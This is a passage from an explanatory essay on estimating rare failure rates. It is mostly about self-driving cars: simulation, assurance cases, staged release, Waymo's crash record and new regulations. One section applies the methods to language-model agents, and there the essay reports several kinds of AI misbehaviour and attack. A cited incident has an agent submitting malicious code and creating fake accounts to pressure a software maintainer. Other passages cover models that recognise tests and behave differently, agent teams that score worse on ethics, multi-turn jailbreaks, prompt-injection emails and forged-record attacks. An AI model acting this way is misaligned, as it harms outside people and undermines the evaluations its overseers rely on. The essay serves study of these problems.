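If the reserve reveals a mistake, the analyst can simulate the missing starting states or record more variables, and combine the parts again. Checking the new estimate requires new complete drives, because the analyst has already used the old ones to correct it.

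## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Analysts can test one in simulation much as they would test a car. Suppose a shop wants an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The scenario is a simulated workplace with invented customers, emails and files, a copy of the payment system, and probabilities for what the customers ask. A run is one transcript of everything the agent reads, writes and does with its tools.

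The scenario also has to include people who try to misuse the agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose confidential data without any action by the user. Nobody knows how often such emails will arrive, so the estimated failure rate depends heavily on a probability the analyst has to assume.

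Some rules are easy to check. A program can go through the agent's tool calls and confirm that no refund exceeds the limit. To check a rule like "never mislead a customer", someone has to read the transcript. When there are thousands of long transcripts, analysts often give this work to another language model, called the *judge*, which makes mistakes of its own.

### What the judge's mistakes cost

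Let q be the agent's true failure rate, f the share of safe runs that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of failures that it misses. The judge then flags a fraction

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

of all runs. Suppose f is 1 percent and m is 20 percent. If the agent fails once in a thousand runs, the judge flags 1.08 percent of them. If the agent never fails, the judge still flags 1 percent. To tell these two cases apart at 95 percent confidence, the analyst needs about 46,000 runs instead of 2,995, and even then a perfect agent has only an even chance of passing.

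This also assumes that the analyst knows f exactly. If people check 1,000 safe transcripts and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for f runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. This interval is far wider than the difference the analyst is trying to detect.

People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged transcript, which would be only about 30 in a test of 2,995 runs, but they won't see the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, the analyst needs about 3,740 clean runs to support the same claim, which is still feasible. The miss rate m is hard to measure because a safe agent provides few real failures to test the judge on. An analyst could plant 50 failures in transcripts, and if the judge caught them all, m would be below about 6 percent for failures of that kind. If the agent can fail in a way that the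 judge never recognises, more runs won't reveal it.

### Longer tasks

Agents are taking on longer tasks, which makes each run more expensive. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A test that runs a 27-hour task 2,995 times amounts to about 40 years of work for one person.

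These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long simulations take to run. An agent may finish the same task much faster than a person, and the cost of a run depends on the model, the amount of text it processes and the speed of its tools. But if the cost per run grew as fast as the time horizon, it would rise tenfold in a year.

### Cutting a task into stages

The refund task has natural stages, such as reading the complaint, checking the account and deciding on the payment. From each stage to the next, the analyst has to carry over the whole transcript and every file, message and database entry the agent may have changed.

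A computer can save an agent's state exactly. Apart from random choices, a model with fixed weights produces its next output from the text it has been given, so an agent restarted from a complete copy should behave like the original. Staged analysis can therefore work for agents. If an agent takes an hour to check an account and five minutes to decide on a payment, the analyst can save its state after each check and run the decision several times from there with different random choices. External websites are harder to handle because the analyst also has to copy or simulate them.

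Reusing stored runs in new scenarios is much harder. The density weights that Pomalapally and colleagues use work only with a moderate number of features, and a transcript of 50,000 words will almost never occur twice. The analyst could reduce the transcript to a few features, such as the refund amount and the customer's mood, but the agent still reads the full text. One sentence in an early email could change what the agent does hours later, and the features would probably omit it.

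Developers could instead design the agent so that each stage passes on only a short form with fixed fields. Stored runs would then overlap much more, but the agent might lose information it needs to do the task well.

### Contracts for tools, permissions and filters

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines contracts over the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Engineers can enforce this guarantee by making the payment tool refuse any refund above the limit. They can then prove the guarantee by checking a small amount of ordinary code, and the proof remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

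Permissions and simple filters suit contracts for the same reason, but the language model does not, because nobody can write a precise rule for understanding what a customer wants. A refund can meet a contract that limits its amount and still go to the wrong person.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and the rules, before the agent observes its surroundings. The second checks that the agent has approval to act in the current situation, and the third monitors its actions as it carries them out. If each layer works with probability 99 percent, all three work with probability at least 97 percent, by the same addition rule that ScenicProver uses.

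Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment requires this structure because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. But they count a single component that performs all three checks as an implicit version of the same structure. So their argument supports making three checks, but it doesn't show that engineers have to build a separate component for each. They also list how to estimate these probabilities from runs that aren't independent as an open problem.

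Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. If one agent can read customers' bank details and another can send emails outside the company, neither can leak the details alone, but the two together can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result needs two capabilities at once. Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks, but this figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a similar privacy problem, in which several agents each give a harmless answer but the combined answers reveal a private fact.

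Spera's title overstates what the paper proves. Two agents that are each judged safe may be unsafe together, but an analyst can merge the lists of their capabilities and calculate everything the two could achieve together. Spera gives a fast algorithm for this. The calculation is only as good as the list of rules for which capabilities combine into which results. Spera also has a commercial interest in the method, since a provisional patent covers it.

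### Teams of agents

Experiments with teams show how much an analyst can infer from testing each agent alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, they had to write consulting proposals for situations based on US enforcement actions against companies. In another, they had to build a news recommender that would get more views by spreading misinformation, and in the last, a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

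With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics scores were 0.48 lower for consulting, 0.14 for news and 0.15 for sepsis. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared for consulting and sepsis but stayed the same for news. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models.

A language model judged the consulting proposals, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. The human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with the model's 0.85 and 0.42. The model correctly rated single agents higher but overestimated the gap.

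*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two software tasks with newer models. A manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or from the gap on the other task.

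Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to agents keeping to their own subtasks. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84 percent of the gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels.

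In contract terms, each programmer could complete its own module correctly, yet the modules together could still break the rule for the whole program. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and give one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

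No program could fully meet the goals of either software task, so the experiments measured which compromise the agents chose. About 30 runs per configuration are also too few to show how often teams cause rare failures.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied a different way a team can fail. They asked a strong model 180 questions about a collection of files that contained forged records. The model either read the files itself or had to rely on another model's report. Both coding products in the table, Claude Code and Codex, let a strong model delegate work this way. The table shows how many questions ended with the forged answer.

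| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model relying on the weaker one | Strong model relying on an equally strong one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, forged note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, forged note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Testing only the strong model would have been badly misleading, but testing each model separately would have given a reasonable warning, because in each row the pair had fewer failures than the two models had separately in total. The pair could have exceeded that total, because the strong model wrote its own instructions for the weaker one. Across the three rows, 57 of the pair's 139 failures were on questions that the weaker model had answered correctly alone.

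Delegation made little difference in some other conditions. When the forgery had no visible signs of being false, the strong model in Claude Code accepted it 175 times out of 180 when working alone and 173 times when it delegated. The attack also did not transfer to a code repository, where the model could easily check the facts.

Few studies make such comparisons. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied attacks that could also work on a single agent, only six tested a single agent for comparison. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard et al., 2025) found that a group's moral judgements could not be directly predicted from those of isolated models, and that peer pressure affected the group even under a supervisor.

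### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling suits language models well, because anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the exact probability of any output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the answers to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

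They also show why a single answer per question is a weak test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. Some of this increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers.

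Angell and colleagues tested only single answers. They give a formula for longer conversations, but its weights could become very uneven over a long task, as they do over a long drive. The method also requires access to the language model's parameters, which outside testers often don't have.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a much larger number of queries. It estimates each query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour and examines how the highest p grows with the number of queries n. In the paper's model, −ln p for the query with the highest p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

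Suppose the worst query in a sample of 100 has a p of 0.001, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.01. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 13 percent of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

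When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they aren't confidence bounds. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

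Wang and colleagues also tested SCARCE, their method that learns a score for subset simulation, on a language model. One model prompted Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 turns to get it to break its safety rules, and a third model, Llama Guard, classified the answers. The data covered 2,016 requests and 40,320 turns. Wang and colleagues then assumed that only a small fraction of users, such as one in a thousand, are attackers, and estimated how often an answer would break the rules across all users.

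The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent, so the true error could be much larger. The reference value for all users was the success rate among attackers multiplied by the assumed share of attackers. Attacks succeeded 5 to 25 percent of the time, so an analyst using plain sampling could estimate the success rate from 300 to 1,900 attacked conversations, with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, and then do the same multiplication. Plain sampling would take the million or more runs that Wang and colleagues describe only if the analyst drew users at random and simulated the harmless ones too.

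The experiment also shows that corrections for a judge or a learned score may not carry over to new conditions. Wang and colleagues estimate how often the score exceeds a threshold, then multiply by

precision / recall

Precision is the share of runs above the threshold that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that are above the threshold. Using the old correction on another style of attack gave an error of about 42 percent. Measuring precision and recall again on labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9 percent.

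### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is in a simulation and act differently, so a scenario that matches the workplace in most respects can still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of simulated runs and always behaves well in those. Of 2,995 runs without a failure, only about 300 then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Those 300 support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a hundred, rather than the one in a thousand that all 2,995 would support. If the agent recognises every run, the runs support no limit. An agent can also look less safe than it is, if it takes risks because it thinks nothing is real.

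In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The test environment had internet access, so the run reached people outside it, although the institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. Their lower attack rate could therefore come from better behaviour, recognising the test, or both.

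But telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. It should have if the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. This is evidence against the idea that bad behaviour in tests is always a response to their artificial setting. When the institute asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so its answers about the scenario did not reliably predict what it did there.

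An analyst can sort transcripts by whether the model mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios would help, and Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past use or a small trial release. Stages could help too, because the analyst can start a run from the saved files and messages of a real workplace, shortly before a risky decision. The customers and tools are simulated from then on, though, so an odd reply from either could still reveal the test.

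## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

A bound from simulation applies to a simulated car in a simulated world. Before anyone relies on it to put a real car on the road, they need to know how much the simulation can differ from reality and decide how much uncertainty is acceptable at release.

### From the simulator to the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking whether a simulator is realistic is as hard as checking the driving software itself. A simulator might predict one software version's accident rate to within one in a billion. The developer might then write a new version that, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Nobody has recorded how people react to this behaviour, so the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would. If they don't, the simulation will miss these accidents,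 even though its prediction for the old version was accurate.

The example shows that a simulator can be accurate for one version and wrong about the next, but some parts of a simulator are easier to validate than others. Braking distance on a wet road doesn't depend on the planning software, so engineers can measure it once and reuse the result. The objection is strongest for simulated people, because their behaviour depends on what the car does. A developer can reduce the problem by checking whether the new version does things that the old one never did, and treating the simulator as untested in those situations. Language-model agents may also behave differently in simulation, because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

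One way to measure the difference is to run the same tests in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a car running the Apollo software and a digital copy of a test site in California. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The tests varied in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The car passed if its centre stayed more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's.

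The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2 percent broke the rule. They then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result agreed with the simulator in 62.5 percent of the runs the simulator predicted would be unsafe and 93.3 percent of those it predicted would be safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests.

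These percentages can't be used to correct a simulated failure rate, though. If one in 15 of all the cases that passed in simulation failed on the track, a simulated failure rate of 2 percent would mean a real rate of about 7.8 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose most of the safe cases from near the unsafe ones. But the five runs of clearly safe cases show only that such cases fail less than 45 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence.

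Fremont and colleagues also simulated four track runs again, using the timings recorded on the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that counts errors in both position and timing. An analyst who knows the largest possible error can add it to the rule as a safety margin. Leaving timing aside, if a car always stays within 1 metre of its simulated path, it will keep at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian when the simulated car keeps 3.5 metres. With an error of 5 metres, the simulated car would have to keep 7.5 metres, which it didn't do in any of the seven cases. The researchers concluded that their simulator was "not yet accurate enough" to provide guarantees about the real car. Their driving software dated from January 2019, so the result doesn't show how accurate current simulators are.

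Developers now have an international procedure for assessing simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from November 2026, explains that the standard covers the performance of a virtual test environment, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The standard applies to open-loop tests, in which recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and closed-loop tests, in which traffic does. But the scope published by ISO (2026) excludes individual models, such as those of a sensor or the car's motion, and the performance of the driving system, so a car can still fail in a qualified simulator. The objection about new software also remains, because no such procedure can compare simulated reactions with real ones that nobody has recorded.

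### Building an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. When the claims are about safety, regulators usually call it a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the central element of new international rules on automated driving, which require the manufacturer to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

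He and colleagues give a condition that is useful for building such a case when the claim is a failure rate below a threshold θ:

measured failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

The system error is the difference between the simulated car and the real one, and the environment error is the difference between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. If the analyst combined results from separate stages or components, the sum also needs a term for errors in how those results were connected.

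One example is the claim that Follower breaks the gap rule on fewer than two in 1,000 drives in dry daylight. The rule requires a gap of 5 to 15 metres. All the evidence comes from complete drives, so the case needs no term for the joins.

| Part of the case | Evidence | Limit at 95% confidence | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound from simulation | In 2,995 simulated drives, the gap always stays between 6 and 14 metres | It leaves this range on fewer than 0.1% of simulated drives | The scenario's probabilities may not match the road |
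| Simulator validity | In 600 real drives, each repeated in the simulator, the real and simulated gaps never differ by more than 1 metre | They differ by more on fewer than 0.5% of drives | Other roads, other drivers and later software versions |
| Choice of rule | Engineers' judgement that the gap rule captures the danger | None | Follower could keep its gap and still hit a pedestrian |

A real drive can break the rule only if the simulated gap leaves the range of 6 to 14 metres, or if the real and simulated gaps differ by more than 1 metre. Adding the limits on how often each happens gives 0.6 percent at 90 percent confidence, which is three times the claimed rate, so the evidence doesn't support the claim. The simulation hasn't helped, because the 600 real drives alone would support a tighter limit of 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence if Follower kept the gap on all of them.

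To reach 0.2 percent, the developer has to argue that differences of more than 1 metre are much rarer than 600 drives can show. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, one this large occurs about once in 1.7 million drives. The claim then holds easily, but this assumes that the normal distribution also describes extreme errors, which the developer has never observed. A camera that occasionally freezes could cause large differences much more often.

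The developer could also repeat 2,995 real drives in the simulator instead of 600. If the gaps never differed by more than 1 metre, that would limit larger differences to 0.1 percent of drives and support the claim at 90 percent confidence. For a single version of the software, this would be pointless, because the same real drives could test the car directly. It would be worthwhile if the comparison remained valid for the next ten versions, since each would then need only new simulations. The saving comes from reuse, as it does with stored runs of an intersection, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues question this reuse.

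### Proving a bound before release

The argument for compositional analysis starts from the premise that developers need strong evidence of safety before they deploy a system. He et al. support a demanding version, which they call *provable probabilistic safety*, where the developer proves before large-scale deployment that the remaining risk is below a set threshold. Formal proofs cover the scenarios they can handle, and statistics cover the rest. As the system improves, the developer lowers the threshold.

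Several fields offer examples of thresholds. For robots that handle objects, one is 10⁻⁴ per item. For self-driving cars, one is a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population, which half the respondents in a survey would accept.

There are good reasons to require a bound before deployment. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so one fault can injure people in many places before the developer fixes it. Pedestrians and other drivers haven't agreed to take part in a test. A threshold set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending billions, that whatever evidence it has is good enough.

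But nobody knows how to calculate all the terms in the condition for a car in city traffic. The system error is hard to calculate, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They call real-world assessment the ideal solution but note that its scalability is limited. For the environment error, they suggest estimating density ratios, which Pomalapally and colleagues warn may fail in high dimensions. If regulators insisted on a complete proof today, they would probably have to block every self-driving car, including any that would save lives.

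### Releasing in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but developers can't justify large-scale deployment with high confidence while that uncertainty remains.

In their example, a developer simulates 10 billion miles, using 100 million miles of recorded road data to build the simulations and 10 million miles of road tests to check them. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the recorded data. If there are 20 kinds of event this rare, about seven will be missing, and together those seven will happen about once every 14 million miles. If every occurrence killed someone, the death rate would be more than six times that of human drivers. Simulating more miles wouldn't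 reveal the danger unless someone added the missing events to the simulator.

Koopman and Wagner propose releasing the car when developers can reasonably expect it to be safe, even if confidence is still low. They expect developers to test as much as is feasible, follow rigorous engineering practices, monitor the cars after release and maintain a strong safety culture. Monitoring uses *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. For Follower, one indicator could be how often the real gap differs from the simulated one by more than 1 metre, which can alert the developer to errors in the simulator before anyone is hurt.

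Releasing in stages also limits the harm if the developer is mistaken. If the developer wants no more than 0.1 expected deaths in a pilot of one million miles, the death rate can be at most one per 10 million miles. Showing this takes about 30 million miles without a death. With the same limit, a fleet that drives a billion miles would need 30 billion miles of evidence. A regulator would probably allow the larger fleet more than 0.1 expected deaths, since human drivers would cause about 11 over the same distance. But the pilot would still need less evidence, and its miles would help to justify the next stage.

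Critics can reply that the warning signs may be misleading. Koopman and Wagner want developers to learn from near misses because they are usually much more common than crashes, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they are a good guide to crashes in difficult, rare situations. A car could brake too late in ordinary traffic once a week without crashing, then hit an obstacle unlike any it had encountered without braking at all.

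Koopman and Wagner themselves warn that a promise to fix problems later can also become an excuse for weak testing. They reject releasing a car that the developer suspects is unsafe and waiting for several fatal crashes before acting. Even before a small pilot, the developer must decide that the car is likely to be safe enough. So staged release still requires evidence beforehand, but the amount depends on how many people the next stage puts at risk.

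### Design rules and run-time safeguards

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would rely less on statistics and more on rules for how the car may drive. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, defines careful driving mathematically. The car must never cause an accident, and it must allow for reasonable mistakes by others. No car can avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic has nowhere to go if another swerves into it. But if all road users followed the rules, there would be no accidents. The rules are also meant to be simple enough for engineers to prove that planning software obeys them, and such a proof would cover rare situations that testers never thought of.

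The car still has to detect what is around it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use statistics for that part. They aim for a rate of one death per billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data, by using redundant sensing systems. If two systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that each system is this reliable would take about 95,000 hours without a failure. But even a few failures with a shared cause would make the rate of joint failures far higher than this calculation predicts.

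Developers can also check the car's decisions while it drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Such a safeguard can protect people from planning mistakes that testing missed, and it may keep working when the developer retrains the driving software.

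The developer still has to establish how reliable the safeguard is. If the driving software proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles and the safeguard misses fewer than 1 percent of these proposals, the car follows a dangerous path less than once in a million miles. To show that miss rate with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs to see the safeguard block 299 dangerous proposals without missing one. Collecting that many in ordinary driving takes about 3 million miles, and driving that far without the car following a dangerous path would directly show, with the same confidence, that it does so less than once in a million miles. The developer therefore needs to produce dangerous proposals deliberately, for example with importance sampling, or prove that the safeguard works. Proof is easier for a simple emergency brake than for Waymo's safeguard, which uses AI.

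A safeguard that relies on the same perception as the driving software also can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. When Fremont and colleagues investigated the collision, they found that Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

### What the robotaxi record shows

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The best independent comparison with human drivers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about the first 50 million of those miles. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. It counted 64 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95 percent confidence interval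 for Waymo's rate is 25 to 40 percent of the human rate.

The comparison took a lot of manual work because American companies have to report far more minor incidents than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports, leaving 977 incidents, then read the descriptions to judge which were serious enough to count. These judgements are subjective, but studies using other methods have reached similar results. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo didn't yet operate without a driver.

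The advantage varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4 percent higher.

Crashes that injured someone were 81 percent less frequent, but this is partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. In Waymo's own comparison, there were 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three instead of 38.

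The absence of fatal crashes in the study is only weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate in the study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of having none. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo has now driven further than that, but its software changed over the several years this took, so the total doesn't describe any single version of the car.

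This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operated. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They add that the result may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo expands. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to a report that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis because they drove into freeway construction zones, a fault that the city data could not have revealed.

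We can learn much less from the record about how strong Waymo's evidence was before release. In 2020, when its public driverless service opened in Phoenix, the cars covered about 74,000 miles there without a driver. Even if none had crashed, that would only have shown a crash rate below about 40 per million miles, ten times the human rate in the study. So the decision to open the service must have depended on other evidence, such as supervised driving and simulation. We can't tell from the later record whether this evidence justified the decision or Waymo was partly lucky.

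Waymo is also the company that succeeded. Teoh and colleagues mention two others whose driverless programmes shut down after serious accidents. One of Uber's development cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. If companies with dangerous cars stop early, the remaining companies will drive most of the miles, and their record will look good even if releasing cars on weak evidence is a bad policy.

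Waymo's record counts against one meaning of "prerequisite", because a developer can deploy a car that turns out to be safer than human drivers in many respects without first demonstrating a human-level death rate on the road. Waymo's total in August 2026 was still below the 275 million fatality-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so its road testing before release could not have met that standard. Yet its cars went on to crash much less often than human drivers. But this doesn't settle whether it is right to expose the public to a risk that nobody has been able to measure.

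The record also does not show how much simulation contributed. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, but Sifakis told 肖 that such totals mean nothing unless companies relate them to real driving and state the test conditions.

The study also shows a weakness of staged release. American companies must report crashes but not the distances they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Without mileage, outsiders can't tell whether ten crashes came from a safe fleet that drives a lot or a dangerous one that drives little. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

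### What regulators require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved global regulations for automated driving that combine parts of all three approaches. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual test tools are credible. They also need an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report how the cars perform after release.

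According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer submits a safety case, and the authorities audit whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures, so the manufacturer can use whole-system analysis, compositional analysis or both, if it can defend the method.

One of the two UN texts, Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The other text is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt. The EU's existing rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, includes criteria for assessing results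 from virtual test tools.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the vehicle drives itself but a person must be ready to take over on request, and Level 4, where the vehicle needs no human driver under specified conditions. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests, and improve their safety measures throughout the product's life.

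The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Yicai's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* explains that it covers approval for sale and oversight of cars in use. IGARR's *China* (2026), which described the standard in March before its final publication, listed a safety case assessment and conformity tests among the methods for checking compliance. Safety evidence will therefore be legally required to sell these cars in China.

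According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The government had published the draft UN template for comment, but regulators would still have to turn it into American rules before it became binding.
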